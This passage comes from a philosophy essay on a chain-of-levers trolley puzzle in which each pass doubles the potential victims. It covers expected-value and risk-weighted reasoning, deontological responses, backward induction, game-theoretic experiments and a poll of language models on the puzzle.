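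Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired version that avoids this by setting aside the most extreme outcomes up to a fixed total probability. With their example threshold of 1 in 100,000 and a malice rate of one in a million, this removes the last ten tracks. The remaining tracks still carry about 17 expected deaths, so the first person should pull. Passing is better only if the threshold is above about 1 in 70,000. At a malice rate of 1%, the first person could justify passing only by setting aside more than a fifth of the total probability, which is not a tiny chance.

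Pruss (2022) sketches a trimming rule of his own, but thinks the biggest objection to such rules is that even small probabilities add up over a long enough run. If 30,000 worlds each ran the chain at a malice rate of one in a million, and every first person passed, about one of those worlds would suffer a massacre, which would kill 520 million people on average. If every first person pulled instead, 30,000 people would die in total. According to Wilkinson, Monton replies that we only live once, so a policy that does better on average over countless repetitions may never do better for us. Wilkinson grants that this has some appeal for choices about one's own life, but thinks that in morality many people's separate choices add up.

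A story by Kosonen makes the long-run defence look less secure. Satan offers to flip a coin for humanity. He will create an enormous number of happy planets if it lands on heads, but everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years if it lands on tails. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, but the chance that heads ever comes up is unimaginably small. People who maximise expected value accept 20 million times and almost certainly get nothing but torture. If one person in a million is malicious, a first person who kills makes a milder bet of the same kind, because the victim almost certainly dies for nothing. However, Kosonen doesn't simply endorse ignoring small probabilities. She finds that people who do so face a serious problem with money pumps, which are series of offers that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

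According to a summary, Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* defends a middle position, that preferences can be incomplete and so neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. If the first person somehow knew that the malice rate was one in a million, this seems the most reasonable view of the probabilities, and it would leave the decision to other moral considerations.

But nobody in the chain knows that. Someone who is 99% sure that malicious people don't exist, and thinks there is a 1% chance that one person in 100 is malicious, faces a 0.28% chance of a killing, well above Buffon's threshold. To get below it, they would have to put the chance of that 1% malice rate at less than about 1 in 2,800. The objection from tiny probabilities therefore works only if malice is rare and the person deciding is very confident that it is.

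### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Ordinary expected values leave out a common attitude to risk, which is that avoiding a terrible result matters more than its probability suggests. The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, to allow for that attitude. As Beckstead and Thomas set it out, each outcome has a weight equal to

*r*(chance of doing at least this well) − *r*(chance of doing better)

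where *r* is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the weights are just the probabilities. A cautious person might have *r*(*x*) = *x*². At a malice rate of 1%, the 72% chance that nobody dies then gets a weight of only about 52%, and the deadly outcomes share the remaining 48%.

Risk aversion makes the case for killing stronger. With the squared function, the 126 million expected deaths from passing become a risk-weighted total of about 250 million, while pulling still kills exactly one person. A cautious person would also pull at any place up to the 29th, instead of the 28th. Buchak's theory also allows people to favor risk, but a moderate taste for risk doesn't make passing the better choice for the first person. If *r* is the square root, the total roughly halves. At a malice rate of one in a million, the risk weighting would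 have to shrink the expected deaths 17,000-fold before passing became better.

Passing is hard to defend as the cautious choice because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, ignoring small chances of terrible outcomes amounts to extreme risk seeking. An objector can still say that we should be careful about killing an innocent person, but that is an objection to the act itself and doesn't concern attitudes to probability.

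### What the rule asks of the 28th person

At a malice rate of 1%, the rule requires the 28th person to kill 134 million people, even though there is a 94% chance that nobody would die if that person passed the decision on. Many readers will take this as proof that something is wrong with the rule, and not only because of the number of deaths.

The 28th person faces the same choice as the first person in a chain of seven, except that every death toll is multiplied by 134 million. In the smaller chain, the first person can kill one stranger to remove a 6% chance that between 2 and 64 others die. Passing would cause about 1.2 deaths on average, so killing the stranger saves about a fifth of a life on average. Hardly anyone would consider that a good reason to kill, whatever they thought about the full chain.

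The 28th person's answer also depends on whether the malice rate is 0.7% or 1%, and no one could defend an estimate that precise about strangers at a trolley lever.

A defender can use this fragility, since the first person doesn't need a precise estimate and can require an enormous margin before killing anybody. Suppose the rule permits killing only if this prevents at least a thousand expected deaths per person killed. The 28th person then has to pass, but at a malice rate of 1%, the 18th still has to kill 131,072 people. A margin would permit the first killing at that rate and rule out every larger one only if it were chosen for that purpose.

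The other reply is that the 28th person would never get a turn if people followed the rule, because someone earlier should have pulled when doing so would have killed one person, or at most a few. This is true, but somebody who finds 134 million people on the track can't change what earlier people did. The defender has to say that killing the 134 million is right, or admit that the number of people killed matters in some way beyond its effect on expected deaths.

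### When people without malice become killers

Repeated double-or-nothing bets have much the same arithmetic as the chain. Suppose a gambler's money has a 99% chance of doubling in each round and otherwise disappears. Playing again always raises the expected amount, so a gambler who cares only about that never stops, and after 1,000 rounds has about a 0.004% chance of having any money left. In the chain, the quantity that doubles is a loss, so by the same reasoning people should stop at once. But the gambler's losses depend only on chance, and the odds stay at 99% whatever the gambler concludes. The harm in the chain depends on later people, who can reason about the lever as well as the first person can.

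If everyone accepts the rule, the first person pulls and one person dies, even if nobody in the chain is malicious. In that case, the person would have lived if everyone had rejected the rule. A defender can treat the death as insurance against a malicious person later in the chain. The death prevents nothing if there is no such person, but the first person can't find that out beforehand.

The outcome is worse if only a few people accept the rule. Suppose nobody is malicious, but one person in a hundred is a preventive puller who believes the malice rate is 1% and pulls at any place up to the 28th. If the first person passes, there is a 24% chance that a later person kills, and the mistaken belief in malicious people causes about 2.1 million expected deaths.

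The defender can reply that if the malice rate really is 1%, adding those preventive pullers lowers the expected deaths from 126 million to about 97 million, because they sometimes end the chain before it reaches the largest tracks. They do more harm than good only if the true rate is below about 1 in 2,000, so people who accept the argument make the chain more dangerous only if they greatly overestimate how common malice is.

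A later person's reason for pulling doesn't change how many people die. The first person would therefore have to count preventive pullers even if they were certain that no malicious people existed. If preventive pullers would pull at any place up to the 28th, passing leads to more than one expected death once they make up about one person in 268 million, or around thirty people worldwide. The argument for killing has presumably already persuaded more than thirty people.

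A defender can accept all of this and say that the first person should take other people's mistakes into account, as a driver allows for bad drivers. The critic replies that people's belief in the argument then becomes evidence for it. The argument would justify killing even in a world without malice, if enough people believed it. Everyone in that world would be safer if they all rejected the argument, but nobody at the lever can arrange this.

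## The case for refusing to kill, whatever later people do

Someone who minimises expected deaths gives a later killing the same weight whether it comes from malice, panic or a jammed lever. People who refuse to pull object that this leaves out who does the killing. A first person who pulls has killed somebody who threatened no one, but if they pass and a stranger later pulls, the stranger has done the killing.

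Defenders of this view can accept that one person in a hundred is malicious, and that passing would then lead to 126 million expected deaths. They still deny that this permits anyone to kill the person now on the track.

### Jim and the captain

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. Because Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if he shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

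Utilitarians think Jim should obviously shoot. Williams traced this confidence to a doctrine he called *negative responsibility*, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that doctrine, Jim is responsible for twenty deaths if he refuses, and it hardly matters that Pedro fires the gun. Williams replied that the deaths would result from Pedro's intentions. Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim that the refusal left him no alternative.

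Williams also worried about what the doctrine does to a person's integrity. As Korsgaard (1986) summarises his view in *The Right to Lie*, people committed to the best outcome can never refuse an act on the grounds that they aren't the sort of person who does such things. They must even think it irrational to regret the act afterwards.

Negative responsibility has a bizarre result in the chain. If 33 people pass and the 34th kills almost everyone alive, it makes all 33 as responsible for the deaths as the murderer, even though most of them did nothing worse than decline to kill a captive.

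Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that the answer was obvious. Jim has better reasons to shoot, though, than the first person in the chain has to pull. The villager he shoots would die anyway, Pedro is standing there with a gun, and the villagers want Jim to accept. In the chain, the first captive may well survive if the first person passes, nobody knows whether any later person will kill, and the captive hasn't agreed to anything. A reader can therefore think Jim should shoot and still refuse to pull, even though far more lives are at risk in the chain.

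### The intervening action

Alan Gewirth went further than Williams in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), arguing that innocent people have an absolute right not to be the intended victims of a homicidal project. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of teaching notes, describes his test case. Terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city, killing thousands of people, unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth says that Abrams must still refuse.

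Gewirth rejected some familiar defences of Abrams, including the claim that he would merely let the people in the city die. He relied instead on what he called the *principle of the intervening action*. Suppose A acts, or fails to act, and C later suffers a harm. A is not morally responsible for that harm if another person, B, acted in between, knew the relevant circumstances, and either intended the harm or caused it recklessly. The terrorists' decision to detonate the bomb comes between Abrams's refusal and the deaths, so the terrorists are responsible for those deaths.

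In the chain, A is a person who passes, B is someone who later pulls, and C is anybody on the track at that point. The principle doesn't depend on the malice rate, so a person who passes isn't responsible for a later murder whether the chance of it was one in a billion or one in three. This view therefore doesn't need to assume that no evil person exists. The principle also covers preventive pullers, since they know what the lever does and mean to kill the people on the track. It does not cover someone who pulls because they think the lever frees the captives. Anyone who relies on Gewirth alone would still have to worry about such mistakes, though the standard chain makes them unlikely by assuming that everybody knows the rules.

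The principle excuses too much. According to another set of notes from Pomona College, it applies to all actions, including those that violate nobody's rights. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, imagines that the terrorists had only demanded that Abrams wear a silly hat. By Gewirth's principle, he could refuse and bear no responsibility for the city's destruction.

The same test works on the chain. Suppose the first person could free everyone for good by pressing a button slightly out of reach, but didn't bother to stretch. If a later person then murdered 500 million people, the principle would put all the responsibility on the murderer, which hardly anyone would accept. In the standard chain, the first person has no such button, and killing a captive is the only way to end the danger. The argument therefore depends mostly on the prohibition on killing, and the principle adds little.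 A defender can drop the claim that passers bear no responsibility, and say instead that people do wrong by failing to prevent a murder only if they had a permissible way to prevent it.

Green also considers the version in which Abrams gives in, and finds that the principle fails there too. This is probably because Abrams's deliberate act would then come between the terrorists' threat and his mother's death, which would seem to relieve the terrorists of responsibility for her death.

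Gewirth let Abrams consider some consequences. According to Pomona College, Abrams could take into account that the terrorists might be bluffing, might blow up the city even if he obeyed, or might accept another deal. The first point is much stronger in the chain, where nobody has threatened anything. The second is weaker, because a pull reliably ends the chain.

### Giving a stranger the lever

Passing looks like an omission, since the person leaves the lever alone. But anyone who understands the rules knows that a stranger will then have the power to kill twice as many people. In her 1967 paper on the trolley problem, Foot distinguished between allowing something by failing to step in and allowing it by removing an obstacle that holds back a train of events. Passing has something of both, because the mechanism moves on by itself but only if the person at the lever lets it.

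Lawyers have a similar problem with people who make crimes possible. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal connection between the first person's conduct and the harm. If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken, and a stranger pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger has caused the forest fire. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the same idea to a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter.

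The law still holds some people responsible for giving others the opportunity to do wrong. In an English case of 1948, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and he had to pay for what a thief took because he had a duty to guard against theft. Someone who lends a gun to a man who has just named his intended victim is an accomplice to the murder that follows, even though the killer chooses freely.

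Someone who passes the decision on knows of no plan to kill, and if 1% of people are malicious, the next person has a 99% chance of being harmless. These facts help, but they don't excuse passing on their own. It would be monstrous to give a stranger control of a nuclear weapon because 99 strangers in 100 wouldn't use it. But unlike the owner of the weapon, the first person in the chain can't keep control without killing someone.

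Even if passing is a kind of wrongful help, that does not make pulling permissible. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) describes Thomson's case of a doctor who has caused the organ failures of five patients. If he does nothing, he will have killed all five. He could save them by cutting up a healthy patient for organs, but Thomson concluded that he had no more right to do so than any other doctor. If the doctor may not kill a bystander to avoid becoming the murderer of five people, it is hard to see why someone in the chain may kill a captive to avoid becoming an accomplice.

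Under Hart and Honoré's test, the passer oddly has a better excuse for what evil people do later than for what frightened people do. Hart and Honoré didn't treat an act as fully free if the person did it under threat or to protect others from danger. A murderer who enjoys killing therefore acts freely, but a frightened preventive puller may not.

### The complaint of the people at risk

If the malice rate is 1%, the two people on the second track face about a 1% chance of death once the first person passes. Over the whole chain, an average person's risk is about 1 in 68. Many philosophers think we have a right not to be put at risk as well as not to be harmed, so the people put at risk might say the passer has wronged them even if everyone survives.

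The strength of this complaint may depend on what risk means. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes risk as the probability of a harm from risk as how abnormal the harm would be. A stranger murdering captives for fun would be abnormal in a way that a die landing on six is not. On the second conception, passing the decision to an ordinary stranger may impose little risk, though somebody might reasonably expect an abnormal one in a row of 33 strangers.

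The first captive has a far stronger complaint against a person who pulls. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, allows that it might be justifiable to avert a disaster by killing an innocent person who threatens nobody, but says that the killing would still wrong the victim. He contrasts this with killing someone whose own actions mean that killing them wrongs nobody. A malicious person with a hand on the lever might be such a person, but the captive plainly isn't.

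The people on the second track would have to complain that the first person did not kill somebody else to protect them. They have a claim to warnings and to any possible rescue, but it is doubtful that they have a claim to the first captive's life.

Kamm reports that Thomson changed her mind about the trolley problem in 2008 and decided that the bystander at the switch may not turn the trolley. Thomson imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself, and argued that a person who could bear the burden of a good deed himself may not force it on somebody else. Since morality doesn't require the bystander to die for the five, he may let the trolley run. Kamm disagrees and tries to defend Thomson's earlier view, but the first pull in the chain is harder to justify on either view, because the trolley isn't heading for anyone.

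### Prohibitions that give way

Many people who think killing the innocent is wrong also think the prohibition must give way when enough lives are at stake, a position called *threshold deontology*. Its supporters forbid killing an innocent person to save five people but may permit it to save a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a prohibition that applies unless at least 1,000 lives are at stake.

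In most examples, the people at stake will certainly die unless somebody kills, but in the chain they would probably survive even if nobody did. A threshold deontologist therefore has to decide how to count lives that are at risk. With a threshold of 1,000, and assuming that malicious people pull at the first opportunity while everyone else passes, different counting rules give completely different answers.

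| What has to reach the threshold of 1,000 | When the first person may kill |
|---|---|
| The largest possible death toll | Whenever malice is possible |
| Expected deaths | If the malice rate is above about 1 in 17 million |
| The actual death toll, with a probability above one half | Never |

The first rule is far too permissive, because it would allow a killing to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. Expected deaths are the more natural measure. Huemer (2010) recommends something close to this in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If a fact would give a reason of weight *W*, then a probability *p* of that fact gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*. But a threshold deontologist who reasons this way will usually agree with the people who want to kill. At a malice rate of one in a million, passing leads to 17,000 expected deaths, well above a threshold of 1,000. At 1%,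 only a threshold above 126 million would stop the first person from pulling. People with thresholds that high would refuse to kill in nearly every case they ever faced, just as absolutists would.

The last rule, under which a threshold deontologist may kill only if the disaster is otherwise more likely than not, forbids the first killing at every malice rate. The first nine later people have fewer than 1,000 victims each, so at a malice rate of 1%, the chance that a later person kills at least 1,000 people is 0.99^9 − 0.99^33, or about 20%. This chance peaks at about 45%, when the malice rate is a little over 5%. At higher rates it falls, because the chain is more likely to end before it reaches anyone who could kill 1,000 people.

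That result helps those who refuse, but the demand for a probability above one half needs a defence. At 1%, the 20% chance is of a massacre that would kill more than 600 million people on average. Somebody who thinks that enough deaths can override the prohibition on killing will find it strange that this risk can't. Threshold deontology therefore supports refusing much less than its name suggests, at least for the first person.

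### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Absolutists avoid that difficulty, because they forbid killing an innocent person whatever the stakes. But they have a different problem with probability, which *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) made famous. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless somebody shoots that skier. The person with the rifle believes it is right to kill a deliberate aggressor and absolutely wrong to kill someone who is causing the danger by accident, but can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

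An absolutist who refuses to run any risk of killing the innocent can hardly do anything, since even driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. The obvious remedy is to forbid an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is above some limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a marksman could shoot two skiers, each with an independent 9% chance of being innocent. He may shoot either one, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%. Stranger still, if one bullet could kill both, the rule would forbid that single shot while permitting each of two separate shots.

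Pulling the lever doesn't raise this problem, because the first person in the chain knows that the captive is innocent, while the marksman doesn't know whether the skier is. Huemer's options for absolutists are to tolerate no risk, to tolerate any risk short of certainty, or to set a limit in between, and all three forbid pulling a lever that one is certain will kill. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that riskier killings of innocent people are worse because they show greater disrespect for the victim. By that standard, pulling the lever is, if anything, among the worst killings.

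The problem comes back if absolutists also forbid people to help with a murder. Passing then risks breaking a prohibition, and absolutists have to decide which risks count. Suppose again that the limit is 10% and the malice rate is 1%. If people in the chain count only the next stranger, each of them may pass. If they count everyone still to come, passing exceeds the limit for the first 23 people. Those 23 people may not pull either, so they have no permissible option.

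Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal trials. If juries must count the risks other juries have taken, the standard of proof must rise towards certainty as the number of trials grows. If they count only their own risks, two juries with the same evidence may have to reach different verdicts because one includes a juror who has served before.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately, because a prohibition on killing exists for the sake of individuals and should depend on what each of them is entitled to object to. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 9% chance of being killed while innocent. In the chain, this reply favours passing, because the first captive would certainly die if the first person pulled, while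 passing exposes the average person to a risk well below a limit of 10%.

But Huemer has a counterexample that closely resembles the chain. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile. Each city holds a million innocent people. If the limit on risk is 10% per person, the soldier must choose the missile, because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk. The chain also keeps individual risks small by spreading a possible massacre over almost everyone alive. The reply by Aboodi and colleagues explains why the captive has the strongest single objection, but it can't show that the many smaller objections don't matter.

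Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a different defence, based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of moral acceptability, and more likely to reach at least one. Tarsney's example is a man who wants to go to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He believes that breaking a promise is worse than missing any pleasure, and that keeping one is better than gaining any pleasure. In the simplest version, if the chance that he promised is at least one half, helping dominates and he must skip the game.

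This reasoning lets an absolutist choose even if passing to a future killer is as absolutely forbidden as killing. A person who pulls is certain to do something forbidden, but a person who passes might not, so passing dominates pulling at any malice rate below 100%. The argument assumes that all forbidden acts are equally bad, so an absolutist who thinks that helping to kill 500 million people is worse than killing one can't use it.

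Tarsney also says that deontologists should assess each choice on its own, so they shouldn't tell a lie now even to prevent themselves from telling five equally bad lies later. In the variant where one person makes all 34 choices, that person might fear that they will lose their nerve and pull at the 20th turn. Gewirth's principle doesn't apply, because no other person intervenes, but on Tarsney's account they still may not kill the first captive. Tarsney admits that assessing choices separately has an awkward result for the marksman. Shooting both skiers with one bullet is permissible only if the marksman could also have shot them one at a time.

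Absolutists can use expected values if they put a ceiling on the value of saving lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving any number of lives is worth less than 100 and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No death toll can then justify pulling, although a person could accept a risk of up to 10% of killing someone innocent to save enough people. With a special prohibition on killing, the ceiling only has to be lower than the badness of killing, rather than as low as four deaths.

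### The murderer at the door

The most serious challenge to the refusal comes from Kant, who shares many of its premises. He held that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is at home. In Kant's view, if you tell the truth, the murderer is to blame for what he does with it, but if you lie and your friend has meanwhile slipped out and runs into him, you could be to blame for the death.

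Korsgaard agrees that a Kantian's responsibility normally ends where another person's free choice begins. But she thinks it would be grotesque to tell the murderer the truth and say you had done your part. He is counting on your honesty and treats it as a convenience. She says that someone who always behaves as they would among good people can become a "tool of evil".

She allows the lie by separating two of Kant's tests. A policy passes the first if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone adopted it. Lying to the murderer passes because he has hidden his intentions and assumes you don't know who he is, so the lie would fool him even if everybody lied to murderers. An action passes the second test only if the people it affects could assent to it. No lie can pass this test, because people can't agree to a deception they don't know about.

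Korsgaard concludes that the stricter test describes how people should treat one another when everyone behaves decently. When they have to deal with evil, they may depart from it, but it remains the goal they work towards, and they may never violate the looser test. She takes the idea of two levels from John Rawls's theory of justice, which has separate principles for ideal and non-ideal conditions. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* objects that the looser test also forbids all lying. If it does, the tests lack the difference that Korsgaard relies on.

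People who pass could be tools of evil in Korsgaard's sense. A patient malicious person in 34th place gets the largest track only because 33 others were unwilling to kill. She would surely approve if the first person could lie to that murderer about how the lever works, or jam it, but the standard chain rules out any such contact.

Korsgaard's permission to lie doesn't extend to killing the captive, though. She says we may resist people who lie or use force because they use those methods, and the murderer at the door loses his protection against lies through his own deception. The captive has neither lied to anyone nor used force against them. Korsgaard also ranks justice above the pursuit of good ends, and respect for people above benevolence towards them, which counts against killing one person to benefit others. She rejects the threshold deontologist's view that very bad consequences are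 enough to suspend the rules, asking why slightly bad consequences wouldn't then be enough too.

Still, suppose everyone at a lever adopted the policy of killing the people on the track to prevent a larger killing. The first person to act on it would end the chain and achieve the policy's purpose, so the policy seems to pass the looser test. The stricter test forbids it because the captive has no chance to refuse, but Korsgaard is willing to suspend that test. In her essay, she doesn't say whether people dealing with evil may ever suspend it against a bystander.

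She also doesn't discuss evil that may not exist. Her murderer is standing at the door, whereas the first person in the chain has only a suspicion about 33 strangers. Discussing a different case, she says we are not supposed to act on the assumption that others will behave badly. That is a reason against killing a captive on suspicion alone, but she doesn't say how strong the evidence of evil must be before her second set of principles applies.

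## The case for trusting everyone to pass

A more hopeful answer is that people should pass because they can rely on the others to pass too, whereas someone who passes only because they refuse to kill can still expect a massacre. If all 34 people leave the lever alone, everyone goes free, which is the only outcome without deaths in the standard chain. A first person who pulls gives up that outcome for certain to avoid other outcomes that may never happen.

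The good outcome also doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice or turn down a reward. In most puzzles about cooperation, each player can gain by refusing to cooperate, but a person who wants as few deaths as possible gains nothing by pulling if the others would all have passed. Such a person's only reason to pull is fear of what somebody else will do. If the people in the chain could stop fearing one another, the only dangers left would be malice and mistakes.

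### Reasoning back from the last person

Backward induction proves that everyone will pass, provided that everyone wants as few deaths as possible, everyone knows this about the others, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

The 34th person would kill about 8.6 billion people by pulling and nobody by passing, so they pass. The 33rd person can work this out, and knows that pulling would kill 4.3 billion people while passing hands the lever to someone who will free everyone, so they pass too. The 32nd person knows what both of them will do and has the same reason to pass. This reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to the first, who would kill one person by pulling and nobody by passing.

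The case for trusting everyone to pass depends mostly on the assumption that they share the same aims. Suppose instead that the 34th person is malicious, the other 33 are not, and everybody knows this.

| Person | Deaths if this person pulls | Deaths after a pass, if nobody is malicious | Deaths after a pass, if the 34th is malicious and the next person pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34th | 8.6 billion | 0 | – |
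| 33rd | 4.3 billion | 0 | 8.6 billion |
| 32nd | 2.1 billion | 0 | 4.3 billion |
| 31st | 1.1 billion | 0 | 2.1 billion |
| 2nd | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The 33rd person would now rather kill 4.3 billion people than let 8.6 billion die. The 32nd person foresees this and would rather kill 2.1 billion, and so on back to the first person, who kills one. The result doesn't change if the malicious person is 20th. The 19th person would rather kill 262,144 people than let 524,288 die, and by the same reasoning the first person still kills one.

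The proof also fails when malice is only a possibility. Suppose the first 33 people are beyond suspicion and there is a 1% chance that the last one is malicious. If everyone else passes, that chance amounts to about 86 million expected deaths. The 28th through 33rd people each have more people than that on the track, so they pass. The 27th has only 67 million and pulls. Everyone earlier can foresee that passing will lead to more deaths than pulling, so the first person pulls instead of passing.

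Language models often produce the backward-induction argument when given the puzzle. In Opper's 2026 poll on the 34-person chain, 23 of 31 models chose always to pass, after the question had told them that an earlier majority favored passing. In Opper's version with no stated end, where 24 people had already passed, five of six models pulled. All five had voted always to pass in the 34-person poll. Their votes are consistent, since backward induction starts from the last decision and an endless chain has none. But the second question mentioned no earlier vote, and the six models read one another's arguments, with two of them switching. Each result is also a single run on a company's website. The votes illustrate the arguments but don't measure how people would behave.

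One vote for passing relied partly on a mistaken sum. OpenAI's model o3 wrote *r* for the chance that any given person pulls and added up the expected deaths over all 34 turns:

*r* + 2*r*(1 − *r*) + 4*r*(1 − *r*)^2 + … + 2^33 × *r*(1 − *r*)^33

It gave the total as *r*/(1 − 2*r*), or about 0.01 deaths when *r* is 1%, and concluded that passing has less than one expected death whenever *r* is below one half. The correct total is

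*r*[(2(1 − *r*))^34 − 1] / (1 − 2*r*)

At 1%, the power in this formula is about 12 billion and the total is about 125 million deaths. The earlier figure of 126 million is slightly higher because it assumes the first person has already passed. The model's answer leaves out the term that grows with the length of the chain. Even this mistaken formula gives more than one death once *r* is above one third.

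### When a hand may slip

In a chain without malice, universal passing and universal pulling are both stable patterns. If everyone plans to pull, the first person kills one captive and couldn't do better by passing, because the second would then kill two. Nobody else gets a turn, so nobody else can improve the outcome by changing plans. Game theorists call each pattern a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no one gains by changing only their own.

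In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test that separates the two. He imagined that at every turn a player's hand might tremble, so that the player makes an unintended move. A set of plans passes the test if there are error rates, shrinking towards zero, at which each player's planned move is still the best reply to everyone else's plans and errors.

Selten's test, which allows for people acting by mistake, rules out the pattern in which everyone pulls the lever only because they expect others to kill. If people can pass by mistake, the decision could reach the 34th person, who would kill 8.6 billion people for no benefit by pulling. That person must therefore plan to pass. If mistakes are rare, the 33rd person does better to pass too, and so does everyone back to the first.

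A mistaken pull kills as many people as a malicious one, so passing remains best for the first person only while the error rate is below the break-even rate for malice, about 1 in 17 billion. Universal passing still meets Selten's test, which requires only that passing be best at some small enough error rates, whether or not real people are that reliable.

A malicious person pulls on purpose, so Selten's trembling hand doesn't describe malice either. It describes someone who means to pass but slips, and Selten let the chance of a slip shrink to zero. Game theorists usually model malice by supposing that players are unsure what the others want, and a well-known experiment shows how much this uncertainty can matter.

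### What a few unusual players can do

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of players take turns with a growing sum of money. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the design. One pot begins with 40 cents and the other with 10. The first player, Red, can take the larger pot or pass. Taking it ends the game and leaves Blue the smaller pot. Passing doubles both pots and gives Blue the same choice. The basic version has four turns.

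| How the game ends | Red gets | Blue gets |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes at turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Blue takes at turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Red takes at turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Blue takes at turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Here backward induction implies that Red should take the 40 cents at the start. Blue gets more by taking at turn 4 than by passing, so Red should take at turn 3. That means Blue should take at turn 2, and therefore Red should take at turn 1.

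Few people played that way. EconPort, an economics teaching site, reports that the first player took the money immediately in 7% of the four-turn games, 1% of the six-turn games and 15% of the games with higher stakes. According to Engineering & Science, most games ended after one or two passes, and players became more likely to take the money as the pots grew. Of the 138 students, one took the money at every opportunity and nine passed even on the last turn.

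McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players believed they might be facing an altruist. At turn 3, a selfish Red can take $1.60, or pass and get $6.40 if Blue passes and $0.80 if Blue takes. Passing earns more on average if Blue's chance of passing is above 1 in 7. The threshold is the same at the first two turns because the payoffs are in the same proportions.

Suppose that one player in twenty is an altruist who always passes, roughly the share they estimated. Altruists alone are too rare to make passing worthwhile. But a selfish Blue can imitate one by passing at turn 2, hoping that Red will pass again and leave a larger pot. In equilibrium, 35% of Blues pass at turn 2, made up of the 5% who are altruists and another 30% who imitate them. A Red who sees a pass therefore puts the chance of facing an altruist at 5 in 35, or 1 in 7, which is just enough to make Red willing to continue. At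 turn 1, Red does better to pass if the chance that Blue will pass next is above 1 in 7. It is 35%, so the small share of altruists leads every selfish Red to pass at turn 1.

The centipede experiment supports the idea that rare people can change what everyone else should do, but its high rate of passing is poor evidence that strangers in the doubling chain would pass. By backward induction, selfish centipede players should stop, and a few altruists give them a reason to continue. In the doubling chain, the same reasoning implies that people who want to save lives should continue, and a few malicious people give them a reason to stop. The students also stood to earn more by passing if the other player passed too, and their choices could not kill anyone.

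Later work also cast doubt on the idea that altruists explain the passing. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* tested a version in which the two pots started out equal and always added up to the same amount, so even an altruist had no reason to pass at the first turn. Yet more than half of these games continued beyond it, according to Engineering & Science. McKelvey, Palfrey and their student Mark Fey then built a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often, and know that others do the same. A player might pass at first, hoping that the opponent is inept. This model fitted both experiments without any altruists, though a few unusually error-prone players still influence how everyone else plays.

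The case for trust is stronger if people make deadlier mistakes less often. Suppose the chance of pulling the lever by mistake halves each time the number of victims doubles. Each later person then adds about the same amount to the expected deaths, and passing beats pulling if the second person's error rate is below about 1.5%. That is much easier to believe than 1 in 17 billion, although the 34th person would have to make the mistake less than once in 250 billion tries. Panic and clumsiness might become rarer in roughly this way, since people presumably take more care with a lever that would kill a billion people. Malice might not become rarer, and a patient malicious person becomes more willing to pull as the number of victims grows.

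### Choosing as if for everyone

Another defence of trust relies on the similarity of the people in the chain. In a 1983 column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people who reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. They should therefore pick whichever option would be best if all of them picked it. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, calls people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on the others in the group to do so too. A person's own reasoning is evidence of what similar people will conclude, but Hofstadter denied that one person's choice magically influences another's.

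He tried the idea on twenty friends. Each had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice applied in their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen people defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15.

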